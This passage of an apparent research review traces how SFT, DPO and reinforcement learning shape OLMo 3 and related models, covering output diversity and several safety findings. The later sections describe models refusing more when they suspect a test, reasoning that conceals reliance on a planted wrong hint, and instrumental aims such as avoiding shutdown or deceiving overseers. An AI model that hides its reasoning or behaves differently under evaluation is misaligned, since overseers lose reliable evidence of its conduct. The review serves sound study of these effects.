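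Other writing habits can affect accuracy. Some of Tülu 3's SFT data for extracting information pairs headings such as "Context:" with requests for very short answers. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions into that layout without asking for brevity. Tülu 3 used 70 percent fewer tokens on average, often giving one word without showing its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2 7B, which had different training data, changed little. The layout of the questions could therefore change the result of a comparison of response lengths.

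To follow habits across stages, they measured how much more often a habit appears when the prompt contains its trigger than when it does not. They did this for three habits in the 8B SFT, DPO and final checkpoints:

- short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- code without any introduction after the words "Write a Python function"
- a particular kind of mathematical solution after a long, elaborate framing of the problem

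Using a difference partly cancels out general shifts, such as longer answers everywhere. The habits generally survived both later stages, but DPO and RLVR strengthened some and weakened others. Murray and colleagues found no simple rule that would have predicted the changes, and they call the evidence preliminary. They suggest looking at which features the preference pairs favor, as researchers have done for length.

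A related habit survived reinforcement learning on mathematics, which should have discouraged it. Tülu 3 sometimes writes code for sympy, a Python library for algebra, and invents the output because it cannot run the code. One SFT dataset combines this kind of solution with problems typeset in LaTeX. Adding LaTeX markup to ordinary word problems raised the final model's use of sympy by 50 percent and lowered its accuracy. RLVR rewards correct answers, but its training problems may have triggered the habit too rarely for the reward to reduce it much.

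Murray and colleagues searched only the SFT data, so their method would miss a habit that began with the preference pairs. Their results show that SFT can create lasting habits, but can't establish what share of a released model's habits began during SFT.

### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin phrase *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which readers often take as a sign of AI writing. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and 12 open checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The open checkpoints cover the base and SFT stages of five model families, plus the DPO stages of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

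The commercial models used the phrase between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.9 in a collection of human writing. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints stayed below 0.5, and the highest reached 1.4. Because most of the open checkpoints use the phrase less often than the human writing does, they provide little evidence about why commercial models use it so often.

The phrase did become more common along the open lineages. The table shows how its rate changed at each stage on prompts that both checkpoints answered, this time measured per 10,000 characters of any kind.

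| Lineage | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 to Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |

These changes are small. The largest is one more use in about 65,000 characters. Excluding responses cut off by the token limit turns OLMo 2's rise at SFT into a fall.

The preference data only weakly explain the rise at DPO. In Tülu 3's pairs, the phrase appears in 86 chosen and 75 rejected responses out of about 272,000 each, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference is clearer in OLMo 2's data, with 253 chosen and 200 rejected responses out of about 377,000. But when Peng and colleagues adjusted for response length and the share of Chinese characters, the phrase was about equally likely to appear in chosen and rejected responses in both datasets. Chosen responses may contain it more often because they are longer or contain more Chinese, but that would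 not explain why the models use it more often per character after DPO.

Reward models, which score responses during some kinds of reinforcement learning, are another possible source. Peng and colleagues had five of them compare original answers with versions that said "Y, not X" instead. Excluding ties, three preferred the original in 68 to 77 percent of comparisons, even where the context gave no reason to mention X or the answer had already made the point. Training with such a reward model could make the phrase more common, but none of the 12 checkpoints comes from a reinforcement learning stage. For DPO, Peng and colleagues propose retraining from one SFT checkpoint with several seeds, changing only whether the preference pairs contain the phrase.

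## Output diversity: three training routes from one base model

A base model asked the same open-ended question 16 times usually gives answers that differ in substance, while the assistant trained from it tends to give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers call this change diversity collapse. It narrows the range of views that users see on contested topics. It also makes a second attempt at a hard problem less useful, because that attempt is likely to repeat the mistake in the first.

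Earlier studies cited by Karouzos and colleagues disagree about which training stage causes the collapse in output diversity. Dang and colleagues (2025) traced it to SFT in reasoning tasks, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO in storytelling, and O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed it to the reward step in creative tasks. None of these studies separated the effect of the training method from that of its data. OLMo 3's three routes allow a partial separation because they use the same kinds of stage with different data.

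### Measuring how alike answers are

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. Their main score is the average distance between pairs of answers:

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

K is the number of answers, e_i is the embedding of answer i, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings. The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers:

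$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by K. Suppose a model answers "What should I cook tonight?" four times. For simplicity, let two answers have a similarity of 1 if they suggest the same dish and 0 if they don't.

| Four suggestions | Distance D | Vendi score V |
|---|---|---|
| The same dish four times | 0 | 1 |
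| One dish three times, another once | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two dishes, twice each | 0.67 | 2 |
| Four different dishes | 1 | 4 |

Answers can differ in wording or in what they claim. A lexical score counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens, corrected for length, so it rises even when answers paraphrase the same suggestion. A logical score uses a classifier to detect whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and it exceeds 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

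The scores for wording and meaning can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, the OLMo 3 base model scored 0.23 for wording and 0.54 for distance in meaning, while the final Think model scored 0.80 and 0.20. After post-training, the stories varied more in wording but were more similar in meaning. The comparisons below use distance in meaning unless otherwise stated.

### Where each route loses diversity

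The study covers 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and 15 tasks, from school mathematics to fiction. The checkpoints are the base model, three each from the Think and Instruct routes, and six from RL-Zero. The Think SFT data came from only two teachers, while the Instruct SFT data came from several sources. The Think route's DPO stage uses about 200,000 delta-learning pairs. The Instruct route's DPO set is larger and adds multi-turn and GPT-judged pairs.

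Karouzos and colleagues report that diversity falls 38 percent from the base model to the Instruct SFT checkpoint. The table instead shows each stage's change from the previous checkpoint, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | No such stage | −4 | +4 | 38 |
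| Instruct | −62 | +24 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | No such stage | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93 |

The same imitation loss therefore removed most of the diversity in one stage and restored part of it in the next. SFT seems to move a model's diversity toward the level in the training data, whether the model starts above or below that level, much as it moved answer length toward the length of the training examples.

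The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Base | Think SFT | Think, final | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
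| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Varied user requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.118 |

On TruthfulQA, Instruct SFT brought diversity almost back to the base level, and DPO then removed more than half of it. Instruct SFT recovered little diversity on PRISM. On WildBench and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it made the answers more alike than they were after Think SFT. The broader data helped on the other 13 of the 15 tasks. On GSM8K, DPO raised diversity, and reinforcement learning then cut it nearly in half.

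On PRISM, the Think and Instruct routes end with answers that are equally far apart in meaning, but Think has a higher logical score (1.04 versus 0.95), and its answers still contradict one another more often. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether those contradictions reflect different points of view or inconsistency.

RL-Zero's 93 percent is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because most of these models had changed little in other ways. They answered between 50 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems correctly on one attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The run that rewarded instruction following is better evidence. It raised the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint met from 44.7 to 59.7 percent, and diversity among its correct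 answers also rose, from 0.333 to 0.371. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a skill without narrowing the answers, at least for a gain of this size.

### Answering without a reasoning trace

The Think models reason before they answer, and this reasoning could steer every attempt to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues took the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints and inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, so that the model had to answer immediately. In the ordinary condition, they removed the reasoning before scoring, so they scored only the final answers in both conditions.

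They conclude that suppressing the trace recovers no diversity and that the collapse is in the learned weights. Their scores support this on most tasks, but not on the three summarization tasks.

| Task | Base | Final Think model, with trace | Final Think model, without trace | Win rate with trace (%) | Win rate without trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2 | 12.5 |
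| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8 | 49.6 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0 | 73.9 |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 | – | – |

The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. On TL;DR, removing the trace restored most of the lost diversity, but the summaries became worse than the base model's, which won 26 percent of the time. Much of the restored diversity may come from bad summaries. That explanation is weaker for XSum, where diversity rose by four fifths and the summaries still won nearly three quarters of the comparisons.

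The strongest evidence that the weights themselves affect diversity comes from comparing two models with equal accuracy. Without its separate reasoning trace, the final Think model solved about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. Diversity among correct solutions was 0.055 for the Think model and 0.119 for the RL-Zero model. Since neither model wrote a separate trace and both were equally accurate, the difference must come from how training changed the weights.

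However, the test removes only one part of the response format. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found that chat templates themselves reduced diversity, and an empty reasoning block does not remove that effect. The Think models also had little training in answering with an empty block, and we cannot tell from the scores whether their reasoning traces had become alike.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer kinds of correct answer

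A model that makes fewer mistakes will also give less varied answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recomputed diversity among correct answers alone, for prompts with at least two of them. On GSM8K, the diversity score fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model for all answers, and from 0.135 to 0.050 for correct answers, so most of the drop is a real narrowing in how the model solves problems. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than a tenth of the drop remained among correct programs.

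The HumanEval figure needs care because filtering for correct programs selects different problems at each checkpoint. The base model solved only 14 percent of the 164 problems even once in 16 attempts, so its score for correct programs covers perhaps 20 problems, while the post-trained models' scores cover nearly all 164. The sycophancy tests that kept only correct first answers have the same limitation.

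Narrowing reduces the benefit of taking a majority vote over several attempts. Voting over 16 answers to each question raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56 to 80 percent. It raised the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to just over 93 percent, because the 16 answers were almost always the same.

### Branching factor in other lineages

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures diversity while the model writes, through the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It calls this number the branching factor:

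$$B=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's distribution over N-token responses Y to the prompt x. If a model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, B is 2, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ten-token responses. If one of the two tokens always has a probability of 0.9, B falls to 1.38, and the effective number of ten-token responses falls to about 26.

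Two models with the same branching factor can have their choices at different points in the output. Over two tokens, one model may have two choices at each step, while the other has four for the first token and only one for the second. The measure also counts two phrasings of one idea as separate branches, so it does not replace a measure of distance in meaning.

On a story-writing task, the effect of each stage depended on the model.

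| Lineage | SFT | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Falls 42.3% | DPO: falls 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Falls 14.9% | DPO: falls 25.6% |
| RLHFlow and OpenRLHF | 4.05 to 2.35 | DPO: 2.35 to 2.17. PPO: 2.35 to 2.17 |

The last row comes from checkpoints that two open-source projects released together. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes the same work, reports a final PPO figure of 2.19 instead. The largest drop came from SFT in that lineage and in OLMo 2 7B, but from DPO in OLMo 2 13B. The study concludes that each stage's contribution depends on the training recipe and the model's scale. Its evidence on scale is one pair of models with one run per stage, so chance could also explain the reversed order.

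Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on new responses from the current model, lost less breadth than a single round. The study suggests this is because new responses expose the model to less common answers. But PPO also trains on new responses from the current model, and it narrowed the distribution as much as ordinary DPO did, so new responses alone can't explain the difference.

The study used chat templates only for the post-trained models, so part of the drop in diversity at SFT may come from the template. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which compares diversity at all four stages of OLMo 2 7B, also prompts the base model with raw text and the later checkpoints with a template.

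*LLM Probability Concentration* also tests whether post-training creates this narrowness or brings out something already in the base model. The Llama 3 70B base model wrote most of each answer, but Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's confidence in the next token was low. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped. The paper infers that narrow continuations already exist in the base model and that a few stock openings are enough to lead into them. That is plausible, but the inserted words replaced the base model's choices where its confidence was lowest, so some of the drop might have occurred regardless of which model supplied them. Having a second base model supply the words would be a useful control.

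### One attempt or many

For problems with a checkable answer, researchers often measure diversity by its usefulness. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, they draw N attempts at each problem, count the correct ones, c, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N are all wrong, and 𝔼 averages over problems.

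Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts at each problem. Suppose model A always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 5 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Model A scores 70 percent for any k. Model B scores 56 percent with 16 attempts and almost 100 percent with 256.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found such a crossover in Tülu 3.1 8B. They sampled 512 attempts at each problem in AMC-23, a mathematics competition. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than the DPO checkpoint it started from when allowed 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when allowed 256. Checkpoints from partway through RLVR also solved more than the fully trained one at 256 attempts. RLVR had made likely solutions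 more reliable and some unlikely ones too rare to find, which fits the earlier argument that rewarding correctness favors repeating the most likely answer.

The OLMo 3 routes show a similar trade-off on 500 algebra problems with only 16 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Correct on one attempt (%) | Correct at least once in 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.0 | 75.6 |
| Instruct SFT | 56.2 | 83.2 |
| Instruct, final | 70.8 | 81.2 |
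| Think SFT | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| Think, final | 76.8 | 78.8 |

Fifteen more attempts raised the score by 27 points for Instruct SFT and by 2 for the final Think model. The reversal of the order in the last column is striking, although the gaps there are only a few points and might not all appear in a second sample.

Li and colleagues connect their result to the geometry of the model's activations. They recorded the last layer's activation at the final token of many input texts and computed the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the activations use:

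$$\text{rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here p_i is the share of the variance along direction i. This is the Vendi score's formula, applied to activations for different inputs instead of answers to one input. In Tülu 3.1, the effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. The researchers suggest that a higher rank helps a model search for solutions, though they call their findings primarily correlational.

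Effective rank can't be used as a proxy for output diversity, because it rose at SFT and DPO, the stages where output diversity usually falls in the other lineages. A model may represent different prompts more distinctly while giving less varied answers to each one. The evidence linking rank to search therefore comes only from RLVR, the one stage where the study measured both.

### What a shared base model controls for

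Because all 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints descend from one base model, pretraining and mid-training can't explain the differences between routes. Almost everything else varies, including the prompts, teachers, response format and starting weights of the two SFT stages. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing SFT data from more teachers to preserve diversity, but they did not vary the number of teachers on its own, so any of the other differences might have had the same effect.

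They also infer that data determine when diversity falls but not how far, since both routes retain a little over a third of it. But the routes are not independent, because every Instruct checkpoint had been through Think SFT. That stage may partly explain why both end at similar levels. Training the base model directly on the Instruct data would test this.

DPO lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by only 4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the starting point, because Think had little diversity left to lose. But DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's diversity, more than a third compared with about a tenth of Think's, so the starting amount doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also say that a model with little diversity learns little from the preference pairs because both responses are close to what it would write anyway.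 However, other models wrote most of those responses, and there is no obvious reason why a rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B should resemble one from OLMo 3. Training each route's SFT checkpoint on the other route's DPO data would separate the effect of the pairs from that of the starting point.

The RL-Zero comparison shows that a model can keep its diversity when trained without SFT and DPO. RL-Zero also kept more of the base model's pattern in Huang and Cai's predictions of which questions a model yields on. But RL-Zero differs from the other routes in its objective, data and number of stages, so the comparison can't show whether those routes lost diversity because of their training examples or their loss functions. It also can't settle the role of the missing KL penalty, which is the study's explanation for Think regaining some variety. The Instruct route had no penalty either and lost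 5 points at the same stage.

Comparing the SFT and DPO objectives directly may need no new training, because Blank and colleagues already ran SFT on the chosen responses, using the same starting checkpoint and preference data as Ai2's DPO stage. Sampling 16 answers per prompt from both models would show how much of the 23-point drop comes from the chosen responses and how much from the preference loss.

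## Evaluation awareness and hint following in reasoning models

Reasoning models such as OLMo 3 Think write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes mentions that the request may be a test. Researchers call this verbalized evaluation awareness. It is a problem for safety testing because developers use refusals on a benchmark to estimate how a model will respond to harmful requests from real users. If the model refuses more often when it identifies requests as possible tests, the benchmark overstates its safety.

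### How far a suspected test can distort a safety score

If a fraction *a* of responses mention a possible test, and the model refuses *g* percentage points more often in those responses than it otherwise would, the benchmark overstates the refusal rate by *a* × *g* points. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) cites an earlier study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. That study found such remarks in about 3 to 6 percent of responses, and in those responses the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often. At the top of both ranges, the effect would raise the overall refusal rate by only 1.1 points.

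The remarks can be far more common, however. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found them in 12.6 to 51.8 percent of responses in their main experiments. If half of all responses contained such remarks, the same 18-point gap would add 9 points.

These calculations assume that the remark causes the extra refusals, but a model would often refuse requests that look like test material anyway. Feng and colleagues studied the link in QwQ-32B by identifying the neurons (single units inside the network) whose activity differed most when the model wrote about being tested, then holding them at their usual level. Holding 10,000 neurons fixed reduced refusals on SORRY-Bench from 59.7 to 54.0 percent. The missing remarks accounted for about 4 percent of that fall, and the neurons' own contribution to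 the refusal direction accounted for 57 percent. The margins of error are wide, but the remark and the refusal seem to share a cause inside the model, so deleting the remark would change little.

A model's compliance can also depend on which kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates suspicions by whether the model thinks the user is testing its ability or its limits. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when it suspected an ability test. A single rate of evaluation awareness can therefore combine responses that make a model look safer with others that make it look less safe.

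### Remarks about testing at each stage of OLMo 3

Bharadwaj and Kirk gave OLMo 3 32B checkpoints 444 harmful or adversarial requests from five safety benchmarks and sampled eight responses to each. They used a judge model to flag reasoning traces in which the model considered that it might be being tested. At the last pretraining checkpoint they sampled, about 1.2 percent of traces were flagged. The rate was high throughout SFT, sharply lower at the DPO checkpoint, and high again after RLVR. Over ten checkpoints within the RLVR stage, it grew by about half on average. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic requests and the lowest rate, it grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

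Feng and colleagues tested the same three post-training stages on two other sets of harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used prompts from MASK, an honesty test, and counted every response with any sign of awareness.

| Study of the 32B model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and Kirk | Low | High | Sharply lower | High again |
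| Feng and colleagues | Not tested | Similar to DPO | Similar to SFT | Substantially higher |
| Heidari and colleagues | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

All three studies found a rise at RLVR, but only the first found a sharp drop at DPO. Their scoring rules may explain some of the difference. Feng and colleagues counted only clear suspicions of a test and left out suspicions that the scenario was fictional. Heidari and colleagues counted signs that were nearly all weak or ambiguous. They also stopped each response at 1,024 tokens, so they would have missed any later remarks. Bharadwaj and Kirk published the models' responses, so anyone could rescore them under a different rule without rerunning the models.

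The rise after RLVR may also depend on model size. In OLMo 3 7B, Heidari and colleagues found signs of awareness in 0.5 percent of responses from the base model, 3.7 percent after SFT, 2.5 percent after DPO and 3.2 percent after RLVR. The final rate is lower than the rate after SFT, and the small rise from DPO to RLVR could be due to chance.

They also looked for a direction in the activations that separates evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. The base model already had one. SFT changed it, and it then stayed almost identical through DPO and RLVR (cosine similarity of at least 0.998), even though the 32B model's remarks became more common. The direction predicted which prompts would produce a remark about as poorly as random directions did, so it may have little to do with the remarks, and its stability may not show that RLVR only made an existing distinction visible. Feng and colleagues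 did find that more neurons responded selectively to test-related sentences after RLVR than after SFT.

### Why OLMo 3 and 3.1 make a cleaner pair

OLMo 3 32B Think and OLMo 3.1 32B Think share a base model and the data used for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. According to their model cards, the only difference is that Ai2 continued RLVR for about three more weeks to make version 3.1. The Goodfire study found that remarks about testing nearly doubled from version 3 to version 3.1.

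Ai2 used the same data and objective for OLMo 3 and 3.1, so the doubling between them is good evidence that more RLVR raises the rate in this model family. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints gives weaker evidence about cause, because Ai2 changed both the data and the objective between them.

The pair still can't show how RLVR does this, because the responses the model trains on change during the run. Remarks about testing might help the model earn rewards, or they might become more common because they accompany another behavior that does.

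The size of the increase is also uncertain. Across the ten RLVR checkpoints that Bharadwaj and Kirk tested, the rate rose and fell at roughly the same points on all five benchmarks. Sampling noise is unlikely to produce this pattern, so the rate itself probably varied between checkpoints. If so, the ratio between two releases depends partly on when Ai2 stopped training each one.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports a similar rise at OpenAI during part of the reinforcement learning that produced its o3 model, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this training included no alignment tasks. Reasoning about graders and oversight more broadly also increased, including on ability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, which also appeared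 in a task where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

OpenAI suggests that thinking about how a task is graded is broadly useful for earning rewards. Feng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for OLMo 3. To test it, researchers would need to compare how often the remarks appear in rewarded and unrewarded training responses, which Ai2 has not released.

### What the training data explain

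Bharadwaj and Kirk conclude that the remarks come mostly from the data. They ran the same judge on the responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data.

| Training response | Written by | Mentions a possible test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | DeepSeek-R1 | 21 |
| DPO, chosen | Qwen3-32B | 8 |
| DPO, rejected | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6 |

The explanation is convincing for SFT. If a fifth of the responses a model learns to imitate mention a test, the model should learn to mention tests. But nobody has repeated SFT without the responses that mention a test to see whether the behavior disappears.

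For DPO, the data point the wrong way. The chosen responses mention a test five times as often as the rejected ones, which should make the remarks more common. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8 percent is still well below the 21 percent in the SFT data. That would make sense if DPO imitated the chosen responses, but it learns from the difference between the two. In the formula for DPO's best fit, used earlier for capitulation, these percentages multiply the model's odds of making the remark by

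$$\left(\frac{0.08/0.92}{0.016/0.984}\right)^{1/\beta}\approx 5.3^{\,1/\beta}$$

This is greater than 1 for any β, so the formula predicts a rise where they measured a sharp fall.

If the rate really fell, something else must have lowered it. The 6,735 prompts are a small part of the preference data, and the remaining pairs may favor more direct reasoning with fewer such remarks. DPO can also make the chosen responses themselves less likely. Bharadwaj and Kirk also name the datasets for the 7B model, although they tested the 32B model.

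The data therefore explain the rise at SFT well but not the fall at DPO, and no data are available for RLVR. Rerunning DPO without the pairs whose chosen response mentions a test would show whether those pairs affect the rate.

### Planted hints

Reasoning can also be misleading about why a model gave its answer. In a case study on the forum LessWrong, Arav Dhoot planted a wrong answer in a block of metadata attached to each question. Dhoot measured how often the model gave the planted answer at each stage of OLMo 3, and the share of those cases in which its reasoning hid the hint's influence, called concealment.

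The test used 100 MMLU-Pro questions that the model could usually answer without a hint, with 20 responses per question at each checkpoint. Gemini 3 Flash judged the reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Follows the hint | Conceals it when following | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About 1 in 10 | Most often, but mainly through broken output | −0.08 |
| SFT | Nearly twice as often, the highest rate | 43%, the lowest rate | −0.11 |
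| DPO | Slightly less than SFT | More than 50% | +0.02 |
| Final, after RLVR | The lowest rate | About the same as DPO | −0.13 |

The SFT checkpoint follows hints most often and is the most open about it. In about half of the cases Dhoot describes, it works out the correct answer, points out that the metadata disagree, and gives the planted answer anyway. After DPO, the model no longer states this doubt. Instead, it changes a constant or drops a minus sign partway through, or reinterprets the question so that the planted answer seems to follow. The final model often justifies its choice by citing other metadata, such as a listed success rate.

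The base model's high concealment rate is not evidence of deception. In 85 percent of the cases counted as concealment, the model produced an extremely long trace, often repeating the question without ever discussing the metadata. In the rest, it gave no reasoning or wrote it after the answer.

A higher concealment rate after DPO doesn't necessarily mean that concealed hint use is more common overall, because the rate covers only responses that follow the hint. Suppose the SFT model follows 19 percent of hints and conceals this in 43 percent of those cases, while the DPO model follows 16 percent and conceals it in 52 percent. Concealed hint use would then occur in about 8 percent of all responses from each model. DPO would have mostly removed responses that disclosed the use of the hint.

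The last column of the table compares ordinary responses with ones in which the model had to answer immediately. Dhoot labels these figures as differences in unfaithfulness but interprets them as differences in hint following, which makes more sense, since an immediate answer contains no reasoning that could be unfaithful. On that reading, reasoning reduced hint following in the SFT and final models but not in the DPO model. The DPO model's difference of 0.02 is too small to support Dhoot's claim that reasoning makes it follow hints more.

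A smaller test on 60 GPQA questions showed a similar but noisier pattern. The study did not examine the training data or retrain any stage, so it can't show why DPO made the reasoning less open.

### Instrumental behavior on 76 tasks

Some aims, such as avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or deceiving an overseer, are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call the tendency of capable agents to pursue these aims instrumental convergence, and some expect reinforcement learning to encourage this tendency because it trains a model to achieve outcomes. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on the checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Think, using 76 tasks. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behavior.

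The rate was 25.0 percent after SFT and 38.2 percent after DPO. During RLVR, it rose to 46.1 percent at step 200 but was down to 11.8 percent by the end. The study also tested the SFT and final checkpoints of the 32B model.

Every checkpoint answered the same tasks, so we can compare them task by task. Only tasks whose outcome changed tell us about the direction of the effect. If a stage had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to gain or lose the behavior, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

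$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\Big/2^{\,b+c}$$

From SFT to the final 7B model, the behavior disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on 3. The exact form of McNemar's test treats these 16 changes as fair coin tosses. Three or fewer heads occur in 697 of the 65,536 possible sequences, a probability of 0.0106, or 0.021 after doubling to cover both directions.

| Comparison | Lost the behavior | Gained it | Unchanged | p |
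|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT to DPO | 8 | 18 | 50 | 0.076 |
| 7B, SFT to final | 13 | 3 | 60 | 0.021 |
| 32B, SFT to final | 17 | 7 | 52 | 0.064 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the overall fall in the 7B model is significant, while the rise at DPO and the fall in the 32B model are not. Changing the outcome of one task out of 76 would reverse either of the first two results. If one task had gained the behavior at DPO instead of losing it (first row), there would be 7 losses and 19 gains, and p would be 0.029. The same change in the overall 7B comparison (second row) would give 12 losses and 4 gains, and a p of 0.077. If the rise at DPO is as large as it appears, a study would need about 150 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

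The fall from DPO to the final model is clearer. Alparslan and colleagues do not give paired counts, but their other figures imply that the behavior appeared on 29 tasks after DPO and 9 in the final model. Even in the least favorable case, with no task in both groups, the split would be 29 to 9 and p would be about 0.002.

The study's own tests compare the continuous scores between SFT and the final model. They are one-sided and test only for a decrease, although the question was whether RLVR makes the behavior more common. The reported p-values differ between the abstract (0.015 and 0.03) and the main text (0.009 and 0.02). Doubling them to allow for a change in either direction gives values between 0.018 and 0.06.

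A larger uncertainty comes from the judge, GPT-4o. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash rescore the responses and report moderate average agreement of 68.75 percent. At the SFT checkpoint, GPT-4o found the behavior in 19 responses, and the two judges disagreed on 19. At the final checkpoint, both numbers were 9. The average difference between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score at each checkpoint (0.303 at SFT and 0.224 at the final checkpoint). The simplest explanation is that Gemini gave all of these responses a zero. If so, Gemini's scores could not fall between checkpoints, and they don't confirm the decline in GPT-4o's scores.

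None of these tests account for variation between training runs, and each checkpoint gave only one response per task. The responses also stopped at 1,024 tokens, far short of the 32,000-token traces these models can write, so GPT-4o may often have scored unfinished reasoning.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may limit instrumental behavior because it rewards narrow tasks and keeps the model close to a reference model. Neither condition fully applies to OLMo 3, whose reinforcement learning also covers general chat and has no KL penalty. Evaluation awareness is another possible explanation, at least for the 32B model, where remarks about testing became more common during RLVR. A model that detects signs of a test might avoid describing a deceptive plan. The study did not check whether the responses mentioned a test, but sorting the saved responses by whether they do would be an easy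 first check.

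## Expressed values: from released checkpoints to controlled mixtures

Many requests have no correct answer, so a model's response has to favor some considerations over others, such as caution over independence. Researchers call these leanings the model's values. Developers rarely write training data to teach a position on, say, immigration, yet models' positions change during post-training. Three studies looked for the stage that causes this change. One tested released checkpoints, and the other two controlled the data by training their own models.

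### Values as patterns of answers

Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed 265 values along the Instruct route of OLMo 3 7B. They give the details in a longer write-up, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* Each of 43,960 requests puts two values in tension. A judge model scores the response from 0 to 6 on each value, and the value with the higher score wins. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such contests into a ranking, then gives each value i a score s_i so that

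$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

A value with a lead of 1 wins 73 percent of the time.

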